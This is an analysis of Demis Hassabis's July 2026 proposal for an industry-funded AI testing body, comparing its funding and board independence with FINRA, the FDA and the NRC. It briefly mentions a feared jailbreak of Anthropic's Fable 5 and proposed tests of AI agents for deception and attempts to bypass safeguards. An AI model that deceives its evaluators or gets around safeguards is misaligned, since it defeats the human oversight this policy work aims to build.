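# Industry funding and independence in Demis Hassabis's proposed AGI watchdog

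## What Hassabis proposed in July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a new organisation to test the most capable AI models before their developers release them. The AI industry would provide most of the funding and the federal government would oversee the work. His essay setting out the plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls the organisation a Standards Body and models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, is funded by their fees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis considers this urgent because he thinks artificial general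 intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away.

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. Hassabis uses that term, but he also offers "public-private partnership" as an alternative and doesn't choose between them. He also doesn't name the supervising agency.

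### The events of June 2026

The essay came out while Washington was deciding case by case how to treat new models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, even to foreign nationals on its own staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued the order was so broad that it had to switch both models off for everyone.

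The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm knew of no earlier US use of export controls of this kind. Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that the government had not published the order. Both models stayed offline for more than two weeks, AFP reported in The Star's *After Mythos saga, Google AI boss wants US-led global watchdog*.

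Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) tied the limits to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which directed agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release. The agencies had not finished the framework when GPT-5.6 was ready. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts waited in Washington to answer questions, and the administration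 then lifted the limits, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

When Hassabis wrote his essay, the United States already had a government tester that had just tested a frontier model, but the country lacked a known procedure. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". The crackdown probably explains the essay's timing better than its content, since he had by then spent months briefing the administration, rival labs and European officials on the plan.

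### The essay, clause by clause

Hassabis covers funding in one sentence. He writes that it would have to be "substantial" and would "likely mostly come from industry". His reasons are that the Standards Body must attract world-class technical talent and needs enough computing power for large-scale testing.

Both reasons seem sound. The computing bill could be large. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking GPT-5.6 to find vulnerabilities. To repeat that effort within 30 days, an outside tester would need nearly a thousand of these chips running day and night for that one model. An outside review might need much less, or more if several labs released models in the same month. But these reasons justify a big budget without explaining why the companies should supply it instead of the taxpayer. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, points to a political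 explanation, which is that the White House would probably see it as a plus that the labs pay.

Some coverage misreported the clause. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, took Hassabis to mean that the private sector would itself provide most of the infrastructure and technical staff, but Hassabis wrote about funding. The difference is important for anyone designing such a body, because a tester with its own money can hire staff and rent machines itself, whereas one that borrows them depends on the lenders for its daily work.

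A body is independent, in the sense used here, if it can set a rule or reach a verdict against a funder's interest without the funder being able to punish it. Scholars of regulation call the failure of independence "capture", meaning that a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Industry funding doesn't by itself amount to capture, but it gives firms a possible way to punish the regulator. How easily they could use it depends on details such as who can withhold payment and when.

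Hassabis writes only that the board would include independent leading technical experts and representatives of open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run). He doesn't give numbers or say how members would be appointed, so his wording would allow a board with two independent experts and ten company executives.

The next clause decides which models the Standards Body would cover. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability, and an organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab". The Standards Body would choose the benchmarks and keep them up to date. Models below the line, for instance from startups or universities, would be exempt. Models above it would be covered whatever their country of origin and whether open or closed. Hassabis hopes that labs will want the title, which he expects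 to carry "significant prestige", and he would encourage those that have it to follow certain practices:

- publishing model cards (documents that describe a model's technical details)
- keeping strong internal cybersecurity
- vetting key personnel
- putting sufficient resources into safety and security research.

A threshold of this kind can change with the technology. The Standards Body would decide where to set it, and its funders will care a great deal about that decision because a small change could bring a company under review or exempt it. Hassabis doesn't say who would run the qualifying benchmarks on a model that its developer has not yet released.

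Frontier Labs would voluntarily share models for review "up to 30 days before release". This makes 30 days the maximum lead time, so a lab that shared its model three days before launch would still comply. Kahn reported the period as "at least 30 days", a stricter version that would make 30 days the minimum. The reviewers would assess capabilities in cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk domains. For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, they could also look for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. In areas that involve national security, the Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories.

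Hassabis proposes that the Standards Body both set standards, which means deciding what must be tested and what counts as passing, and run the tests. The labs would be involved in setting standards, because the evaluations would at first be developed "in consultation with Frontier Labs". The Standards Body would only eventually build held-out tests, whose questions developers have not seen and so cannot train a model to pass. He suggests refreshing the evaluations perhaps every quarter and encouraging outside auditors to help with the assessments and with new benchmarks. In its first phase, the Standards Body would therefore depend on the companies for money, models and part of its expertise. He presents the reliance on their expertise as temporary.

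The voluntary phase would end once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". After that, "formalisation could quickly follow", meaning a frontier model would have to pass the assessment before deployment in the US. Hassabis doesn't say who would judge the protocol effective, or whether making it mandatory would need a new law. Until then, he attaches no consequence to a bad result, so a lab could release a model despite a worrying report. Labs would also work with the Standards Body on critical vulnerabilities found after release.

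The last power is the most far-reaching. The framework could be "ratcheted up" if the situation demanded it, as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Semafor summarised this as potentially "a mandated pause", which is stronger than the text, since coordinating a slowdown could equally mean ordering one or convening companies that have already agreed to it. The proposal again leaves unspecified who would decide that a slowdown is necessary. If the board decides, its composition matters more than anything else in the plan, because a slowdown would hurt every funder at once. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* (2026) ended with the question of whether a body funded by the labs could ever tell them to stop.

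### What Hassabis added in interviews

Several features that people now associate with the plan, most importantly an independent majority on the board, are not in the essay. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would outnumber the rest, and that the board would seat winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize) and other credentialed experts alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world. This is a much stronger commitment than the essay's "includes", but he made it only in an interview, and it leaves open who would pick the independent members and what would disqualify a candidate. Many leading AI researchers have worked for the labs or hold stakes in them, so a Turing Award is better evidence of competence than of independence from the labs.

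Hassabis also told Axios that he wanted the Standards Body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026. He warned that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber capabilities and much more serious biological and nuclear ones. He stressed that the labs' own future closed models would bring risks as well.

Hassabis explained his choice of a hybrid in an interview with The Economist. InternetUA's *Контроль за найпотужнішим ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, quotes him as saying that the organisation should not be simply an industry body, and that an ordinary government department would be too slow and lack the necessary resources. His reasons, at least as quoted there, all concern the government department, and he treats the case against a trade body as obvious. Readers concerned with independence most need that case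 explained, because a trade body and the Standards Body would get most of their money from the same companies. Any difference between them would have to come from the board, the terms of payment and the federal supervisor.

InternetUA also reports that he would stop classifying models by the computing power used to train them and use test results instead. The essay includes the benchmark threshold but no explicit rejection of classification by computing power.

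### What the essay leaves open about money

Beyond "substantial" and "mostly", Hassabis gives no financial terms. Someone drafting a charter from the essay would have to settle at least these points:

- The size of the budget. There is no figure, and no method for arriving at one, such as a cost per model tested.
- The shares. Companies could pay equally, or by revenue, or by the number of models they submit. "Mostly" also implies some other payer, presumably the government, for an unstated remainder.
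- Whether payment is compulsory. Hassabis says that submitting models would begin as voluntary and might become compulsory. He says neither about paying.
- Who approves the budget. It could be the board, the supervising agency, Congress or the companies themselves.

The third point causes a problem in the voluntary phase. If both submission and payment are optional, a lab that dislikes a finding can withdraw its models and its money together. The Standards Body would therefore fail the definition of independence above from its first day. Making payment compulsory from the start, even while testing remained voluntary, would remove much of that threat, and the essay doesn't rule this out. The fourth point is easier to overlook, but a company that can't refuse to pay may still get its way if it has a vote on next year's budget.

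### Why people call the plan "IAEA-style"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body that inspects nuclear facilities and gets its funding from member states. The July essay does not mention it. The IAEA label comes from Hassabis's statements over the previous three years, and perhaps also from headlines about a "global watchdog".

DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* quotes Hassabis in October 2023 as wanting to start with something like the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists. He then wanted to build an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries run jointly, and "maybe", one day, an equivalent of the IAEA that "actually audits these things". Later accounts often conflate the CERN idea, which was about joint research, with the IAEA idea, which was about inspection.

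There is less on record for 2025. In April, *AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, 2025) reported that Hassabis was calling for both a CERN-style research hub and an IAEA-like overseer, but gave no quotation. In an interview with Perrigo that month, published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he asked for international standards but named neither institution. By 2 June, he had told a London audience that international cooperation on AI rules was needed but "difficult" given the geopolitics at the time, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

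Hassabis still favored his older ideas earlier in 2026. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. He answered "I think so", then spoke of "an international CERN equivalent" for the final steps to AGI (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he wished for an international body "maybe similar to the atomic agency". That interview probably dates from April 2026, because it includes a claim about the scale of AI's impact that he made that month, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

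The July text names FINRA, a domestic regulator, and treats international agreement as something that might follow. Kellerman, in *AI*, read this as a judgement that starting in one country is better than not starting. That fits InternetUA's account of the Economist interview, in which Hassabis said that waiting for a global consensus could drag on, and that other countries would adapt to American rules to keep access to American technology and the American market.

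The change of model also changed who would pay for the testing. When Stebbings asked who should verify AI systems, Hassabis replied that "ultimately it's got to be government", with public bodies such as Britain's AI Safety Institute doing the technical work. In July he proposed giving that work to a body that would get most of its money from the labs.

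## FINRA, the regulator he took as a model

Hassabis mentions FINRA in half a sentence and doesn't say which of its features he would copy. Anyone designing the watchdog therefore has to work out which features protect FINRA's independence from the firms that fund it, and whether an AI body could have them too.

FINRA is a not-for-profit corporation that oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. It examines the firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break its rules. It dates from 2007, when an older self-regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

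### What firms pay

According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), operating revenue in 2025 was $1,663.0 million, from three sources:

- Regulatory fees from member firms brought in $990.9 million, or 60%, after rebates.
- User fees brought in $386.5 million, or 23%. They pay for services such as registering brokers, running qualification exams and resolving disputes.
- Contracts brought in $285.6 million, or 17%, mainly for regulatory work on behalf of exchanges and for running the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of US securities trading.

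Firms and their brokers also pay many of the user fees. On a broader count that includes fines, about 81% of net revenue arose under the rules and by-laws that govern FINRA's dealings with firms and brokers. FINRA takes no government funding.

FINRA's regulatory fees depend on a firm's gross revenue, number of registered staff, trading activity and branch offices. The annual minimum is $1,200, according to AltsWire's *FINRA Returns $100 Million in Regulatory Fees to Member Firms*. The fees are a levy, a charge that every firm in a defined class must pay whatever the regulator decides about it. A favourable decision therefore doesn't lower a firm's bill or raise FINRA's income. But FINRA does have a mild interest in a busy market, because its fee income rises with trading volumes and industry revenues, as happened in 2025. An AI body with a similar levy on revenue would gain from the labs'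 growth and could lose income if it coordinated a slowdown.

FINRA accounts for fines separately. Its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives a total of $74.2 million for the year. The operating budget assumes no fines, and staff pay doesn't depend on them. The board or its finance committee can spend the money on one-off projects that improve oversight or compliance, on education and training, on capital projects required by new legal or audit rules, or on rebuilding depleted reserves. FINRA therefore can't count on fines to balance its budget, although some of the money returns to the industry as services. Of the $84.9 million in qualifying 2025 spending, $9.0 million went on compliance help for member firms, including conferences and free webinars.

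FINRA also holds about $2.3 billion in reserves, which it built mainly by selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. Its expenses in 2025 were $1,715.6 million, so it could operate for about 16 months with no income. A new AI body would have no such reserves unless someone funded them in advance.

In 2025 FINRA collected more than it expected, and its board approved $150 million in rebates. In a letter to its members, FINRA (2026) said that the board approves all major financial decisions, including the budget, fees and rebates. For a $100 million rebate, each eligible firm would recover its minimum fee plus a share of the remainder in proportion to its other regulatory fees, so the largest payers would get the most back. The letter carried the names of FINRA's chief executive, board chair and finance committee chair. Both chairs are brokerage executives. FINRA's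 staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 in 2025, after a buyout programme and a restructuring.

The episode shows that firms can have a say over money that none of them could have withheld. It would be too strong to say that the industry drained the budget, because FINRA aims to break even over time and still finished the year with net income of $252.8 million.

### Why a single firm can't starve FINRA

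Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that resents a fine can't stop paying FINRA's fees without giving up its business. This requirement probably protects FINRA's independence more than anything in its by-laws.

The SEC provides a second layer of protection. Markets Media's *In Unusual Upset of an Incumbent, Finra Board Elects New Small-Seat Representative* explains that FINRA's board decides which rules to propose, but the SEC must approve them. FINRA must also file any new or changed fee with the SEC, which publishes the filing for public comment. A firm or broker that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members with a grievance can therefore go to the SEC instead of putting pressure on FINRA's budget, and the public has some protection against rules that firms write for their own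 benefit.

How much protection SEC oversight provides depends on how closely the SEC examines FINRA. *FINRA Governance Review* (Stoltmann and Edwards, 2017) cites a 2012 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the SEC had conducted "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay. The SEC had checked that the board had the right mix of seats, but it hadn't examined conflicts of interest. FINRA now says the SEC comprehensively oversees its budget, governance and compensation.

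A court can strike down a charge even after the SEC has approved it. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model for the Consolidated Audit Trail that put two-thirds of the cost on the industry and one-third on FINRA and the other self-regulatory organisations. A federal appeals court threw out the model in July 2025, and the SEC approved a temporary replacement in March 2026.

Firms have more influence together than any one of them has alone. They elect some of the governors and sit on advisory committees, and their representatives can serve as adjudicators in certain disciplinary cases. FINRA presents the firms' involvement as a strength of self-regulation, because they know the business. Hassabis has a similar reason for consulting the labs on tests, and in both cases the regulator gets expertise from people who have an interest in the outcome.

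### The disciplinary record

In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations that had a specific cause. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235, and it expelled one firm and suspended four. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution to investors.

FINRA took 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). InvestmentNews linked the drop to the Trump administration's retreat from regulation, but also described a steady decline over the past decade. Total fines rose from $66.0 million to $77.6 million in FINRA's accounts, where the 2025 figure includes $3.4 million in surrendered gains. FINRA says it has expanded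 a programme that lets firms fix problems informally before they lead to a formal review. Fewer cases could mean weaker enforcement or earlier correction, and the counts don't show which. A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, since FINRA was returning fees to its members at the time. Secure funding makes strict enforcement possible, but a regulator's leaders still have to choose it.

Critics have long argued that FINRA is too lenient with the brokerage firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has repeatedly accused it of serving those firms more than the investors it is supposed to protect, Kahn reports. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar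 fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations."

Bennett's criticism seems the most useful to a designer, because he ran the department and describes a mechanism. A fine deters a firm only if it exceeds what the firm saves by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance of not getting caught. FINRA's fines in 2025 averaged roughly $170,000 per case by Eversheds Sutherland's count, but that average mixes individual brokers with global banks, so it doesn't show whether the largest firms pay enough. Once the Standards Body's testing became mandatory, a model that failed couldn't be sold in the United States, which a lab would find much harder to treat as a running cost than a fine. During the voluntary phase, however, a lab wouldn't face any fine.

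The most specific complaint is about FINRA's use of a warning label for firms with a significant history of misconduct. Under Rule 4111, FINRA can designate such a firm as "restricted" and make it set aside money for unpaid arbitration awards. Since June 2023 it has been able to show the designation on BrokerCheck, its public database of brokers. Rozen (2024) reported in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* that no firm had the label nine months later, citing a review by SLCG Economic Consulting of the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones. Kahn adds that SLCG found none in the whole first year, and that it identified at least 13 firms that should have received the label, based on public information about customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms.

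FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that meeting the first numerical criteria only begins an annual review and does not automatically restrict a firm. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* compares the process to a funnel. A firm that enters it gets one chance to avoid the obligations by cutting staff. It can also argue its case to FINRA's supervision department and then ask for a hearing. A spokesperson told Rozen that the evaluation had started in June 2023 and was continuing, but declined to say whether FINRA had designated any firms.

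FINRA had reason to be careful with the label, having acknowledged to the SEC that publishing it might put some firms out of business (FINRA, 2022). InvestmentNews' *Finra can start indicating on BrokerCheck whether firm is ‘restricted’* reported that the SEC approved publication partly because it expected firms to change their behaviour to avoid the label. There is some evidence that they did. Lawyers for brokerage firms told Rozen that their clients had avoided the label, and firms had begun dismissing brokers with poor records in 2022.

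So the missing labels could mean that FINRA was lenient or that the rule had already worked. SLCG's count of 13 supports the first explanation, but it is an outside estimate from a company that often provides expert testimony for investors suing brokers. FINRA could have largely settled the question by publishing how many firms entered the review process and at what stage each one left. An AI body that gave labs a private chance to fix a model before the verdict would also be suspected of leniency, and could avoid much of that suspicion by publishing such counts from the start.

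The rule also bears on whether FINRA treats large firms more gently. Longo reports in *Finra's Risky Broker-Dealer Rule Has Significant Gaps, PIABA President Says* that, as of 2019, 1.3% of small firms and 2.5% of mid-size firms met the preliminary criteria, but no large firm did. Yet according to Rozen, FINRA's 2019 proposal identified five large firms with 750 or more disclosure events each over the previous five years. Disclosure events are entries such as complaints and disciplinary actions on a broker's or firm's record. A firm with many thousands of brokers will collect more of them than a firm with fifty, so this isn't proof of favouritism. Testing for that would require comparing the penalties for similar violations at firms of different sizes.

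### Who sits on FINRA's board

FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* says the by-laws call for 16 to 25 governors and require public governors to outnumber industry governors. The board now has 23 seats: 12 for the public, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. Small firms, with no more than 150 registered staff, elect three of the industry governors, mid-size firms elect one, and large firms, with 500 or more, elect three. The other three industry seats represent particular kinds of business. Small firms therefore elect as many governors as large firms, although the large firms presumably pay far more in fees.

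The public majority resulted from a scandal. Academics found evidence that brokerage firms had colluded to widen spreads, the gaps between the prices at which they buy and sell shares. It later emerged that the NASD had long known the facts and had done nothing to protect the public. Stoltmann and Edwards write that the NASD then agreed to give non-industry governors a majority.

The public governors' majority is thin, because if one of them sides with a united industry bloc, the vote is 11 to 11 and the chief executive decides. The chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor and the chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial. FINRA (2026) announced in July that the board had re-elected him. The by-laws give the chair little authority beyond presiding over meetings.

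A rule about the number of public seats can also stop working even if everyone follows it. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raise this worry about FINRA in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They use the term "composition drift" to mean that conflicts of interest among the public's representatives can shift over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. The board might still have 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, but some of the 12 would have acquired industry ties or arrived with them.

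In 2017, Stoltmann and Edwards raised concerns about 5 of FINRA's 13 public governors. The chairman, William Heyman, had first joined the NASD's board as an industry governor. The NASD reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as "public" in 2006, although he worked for the insurer Travelers throughout. Another public governor joined FINRA's board in 2013 and, a year later, the board of Legg Mason, an asset manager with a brokerage subsidiary. By 2017 he held Legg Mason shares worth more than $500,000. A third was a director of the investment company Blackstone, which also had brokerage subsidiaries, while she chaired the committee that nominates public governors.

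All three could serve because the by-laws bar a public governor from having a "material business relationship" with a broker but don't define the phrase. FINRA's arbitration rules were stricter and excluded employees of hedge funds and other financial firms from serving as public arbitrators, yet the co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund sat on the board as a public governor.

Stoltmann and Edwards were not neutral, since both were on the board of the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in claims against brokers. They also proposed a slate of replacements with records of investor advocacy. Their evidence concerns governors' careers, directorships and shareholdings, and they don't show that these led any governor to vote for the industry. Still, the concern wasn't confined to claimants' lawyers. *Finra needs to get serious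 about its pledge to protect investors* (2017), an editorial in the trade publication InvestmentNews, noted that FINRA had faced criticism over the makeup of its board before.

At least four of the current public governors used to run a regulator or a division of one, and another is general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund. Two others used to be industry executives, one as chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and the other as chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. FINRA defended its latest appointments, which include the former Piper Sandler executive, by citing expertise and diverse perspectives. Regulators also move into industry. One of the new industry governors, Dan Gallagher of the trading app Robinhood, used to be an SEC commissioner.

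FINRA's *Article I Definitions*, from the by-laws of its subsidiary FINRA Regulation, treats someone as an industry director if he or she worked as an officer or employee of a broker in the prior year. On that test alone, a former executive can count as a member of the public after twelve months.

### The board Hassabis described

Hassabis wants an independent majority, which is essentially FINRA's rule. FINRA's experience suggests that such a majority will do little unless the charter also settles who counts as independent, who appoints the independent members and which decisions they control.

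Of the other members he would seat, open-source representatives are the hardest to classify. The framework would cover open models as well as closed ones, so a company that releases a powerful open model could be a Frontier Lab, and its employee would then in effect be an industry member. A university researcher who builds small open models would be in a different position, because the framework would exempt non-frontier models. Government members may be independent of the labs but still answer to an administration that wants a particular result.

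The charter would need a more precise test for the experts than "material business relationship". It could list the ties that disqualify a candidate, such as shares or options in a lab, paid consulting, research grants and free computing time. It could also require governors to report new ties every year and to leave if they acquire a disqualifying one. A one-year wait after employment looks too short if a former employee still owns shares. Strict rules would shrink the pool of candidates, because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

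How public governors are chosen matters as much as who is eligible. FINRA's board chooses them from a list that its own nominating committee draws up, so industry governors help choose the people who are supposed to balance them. The Massachusetts securities regulator objected to this in 2007 and proposed that investor groups help select the public governors. For an AI body, scientific academies and consumer organisations could each appoint some of the public members. The federal supervisor could appoint them instead, but that would make the board more dependent on whoever holds office.

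FINRA sets a good precedent by allowing only public governors on the committee that reviews executive pay, so no brokerage executive can reward or punish FINRA's managers there. Its finance committee is a doubtful precedent because an industry governor chairs it. A Standards Body that wanted protection from its funders would do better to put independent members in charge of both committees.

FINRA's division of industry seats would be hard to copy. Its thousands of member firms can elect seven governors, and small and large firms often want different things. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so each would probably expect its own seat, and every industry member would then represent a major funder. Reserving some industry seats for startups below the frontier would reduce the major funders' share. Startups also have an interest in where the Standards Body sets the threshold.

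### FINRA and the Standards Body compared

| | FINRA | Standards Body as Hassabis proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Payers | About 3,200 firms | Probably a handful of very large companies |
| Participation | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary at first, with mandatory testing possible later |
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | None yet |
| Basis of fees | Revenue, staff, trading and branches | Open |
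| Reserves | About $2.3 billion | None at the start |
| Board | 12 public, 10 industry, 1 chief executive | Independent majority, numbers open |
| Choice of independent members | The board, from its own committee's nominees | Open |
| Federal supervisor | SEC | Open |
| What it examines | Conduct of firms and brokers | Capabilities of models, before release |
| Heaviest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | None at first, later exclusion from the US market |
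| Appeals | To the SEC, then federal courts | Open |

A drafter could fill in most of the open entries by borrowing from FINRA, but not the number of payers, because no charter can change how few companies build frontier models. If five labs paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the industry's contribution, and a Standards Body that drove one away might have to dismiss some of its testers. FINRA would have to lose about 640 average-sized firms to lose the same share of its regulatory fees. When it expelled a firm in 2025, about 3,200 others were still paying.

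Compulsory membership protects FINRA from this kind of loss. Membership in the Standards Body would be voluntary at first, so the labs could most easily leave in the years when it was setting its first thresholds and reporting its first unwelcome results.

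## Collecting money from the companies without depending on them

The damage a lab could do by leaving depends on the kind of payment set out in the charter. Its drafters can choose among gifts, membership fees, a fee for each model reviewed, a compulsory levy and a tax. These options can be compared by who can withhold the money and how strict regulation would affect the regulator's income.

### Five ways to pay

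Gifts are the quickest funding to arrange because labs could send money within weeks, without a new law. That would help if the Standards Body is to open within months. But a donor can stop giving at any time without saying why, so every harsh report puts the next gift at risk. Gifts don't guarantee leniency, because a lab that expects to do well may prefer a strict tester whose pass would impress people. The Standards Body would still have to guess how strict a tester each donor was willing to fund.

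A membership fee follows a published schedule, so a lab couldn't quietly halve its payment after a bad result. It would have to resign, which people would notice. How much that deters a lab depends on what it would lose by resigning. FINRA's members would lose their business, which is why their fees work like a levy. A member of a voluntary Standards Body would lose little beyond the prestige of the Frontier Lab title, unless large customers began to buy only from members. Federal agencies could be the first to do so.

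If labs pay for each model reviewed, they can withhold money by releasing fewer models or by not submitting them. If a lab pays on submission and gets no refund when its model fails, the regulator loses no money from a single strict verdict. But while submission is voluntary, a reputation for strictness could still cost it a lot of fees. This risk is greater if labs can choose among several testers, as bond issuers choose among credit-rating agencies.

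Companies cannot lawfully withhold a levy, though they can sue, lobby for a lower rate or argue that they fall outside the class that has to pay. As with FINRA's fees, strict decisions would reduce the regulator's income only if they shrank the industry, and the regulator can avoid even that loss by setting the total it will collect in dollars and recalculating the percentage each year. The main drawback is delay, since forcing companies to pay would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

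A tax goes to the Treasury, and Congress then decides how much the regulator gets. The labs can't withhold the regulator's money, but if it angers them, they may lobby the committees that write its budget. Congress could also give a strict regulator more money if voters were worried about AI. A special tax on AI companies would still fit Hassabis's statement that funding would mostly come from industry, because he doesn't say that the money has to go directly to the Standards Body.

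Regulators in medicine, nuclear power and auditing already collect large sums from companies, and most of them combine two or more of these methods.

### Drug companies and the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. It charges them user fees, which pay for much of its review work. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, a company now pays $4,600,753 to submit an application that requires clinical data, and half as much for one that doesn't. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application.

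The FDA keeps the application fee if it turns the drug down, so it loses no money by refusing. A refusal may give it more work, because the company can usually resubmit without paying again. The company gets 75% back if the FDA refuses to file the application, or if the company withdraws it before the FDA files it. After filing, the FDA alone decides whether to refund anything, and it can do so only if it has done no substantial work. An AI tester could copy these rules almost word for word.

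The FDA sets its fee rates to meet a revenue target, so approving another drug mostly lowers the yearly product fee for other companies rather than raising the agency's revenue. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* that the base target for fiscal 2027 is about $1.52 billion, almost 6% more than the year before. The rates still fell, presumably because the FDA expected to spread the total over more applications and products.

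No single company can withhold its fee, but the industry as a whole has more influence when the fees come up for renewal. Congress authorises them for five years at a time, and the current authority runs out in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the money will pay for, including how fast the agency will review applications.

Congress introduced the drug-company fees in 1992 to shorten reviews, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a target date were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons, or to receive a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. After FDA staff disputed some of the data, Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their dataset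 but stood by the association.

*Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) compared drugs from before and after the fees began and reached a more reassuring result. Approvals had become faster, but the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had not changed significantly. This is compatible with the earlier finding about deadlines. Withdrawals are rare, so a comparison of two periods could easily miss a modest effect, and deadlines may do harm only in the cases that reviewers have to hurry. The most difficult applications may also take the longest and therefore bunch up near the deadline, in which case the deadline would be causing less harm than the pattern suggests.

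Both studies investigate the problem of the promise of speed that came with the drug companies' money. Neither shows that the FDA approved bad drugs to please those companies. A Standards Body could easily make the same kind of promise, for instance if labs made their funding conditional on a verdict within 30 days. One safeguard would be to let testers report that they hadn't finished, and to bar anyone from counting that report as a pass.

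### Reactor operators and the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civil nuclear sites in the United States, has to recover nearly its whole budget from applicants and licensees, apart from some activities that the law excludes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules* (2026) gives a budget of $971.5 million for fiscal 2026. Of this, the industry had to supply $818.8 million:

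- $188.2 million in service fees for work such as licence reviews and inspections, much of which the NRC bills at $337 an hour.
- $630.6 million in annual fees. The 95 operating power reactors paid $5.554 million each, whatever their size, plus $325,000 each for the oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning.

The NRC sets each reactor's annual fee by dividing a fixed sum by the number of reactors. When the Palisades plant returned to service, the number rose from 94 to 95, and each share became slightly smaller than it would otherwise have been. If one reactor closed, the others would each pay about $59,000 more and the NRC would lose no revenue. By law, the fee should not, if practicable, exceed its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, now $6.537 million. At the current budget, the NRC could lose 14 reactors before the fee reached that limit. If five labs paid equal shares, losing one would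 raise each remaining lab's bill by a quarter.

Taxpayers cover the excluded activities, including $13.7 million for fee exemptions at non-profit educational institutions and $10.4 million for small-business discounts. Similar exemptions and discounts may be a good use of the Standards Body's non-industry funding. Someone would have to check whether a university's or startup's model had crossed the frontier threshold, and it would be odd to charge either of them for a test that showed the model was exempt.

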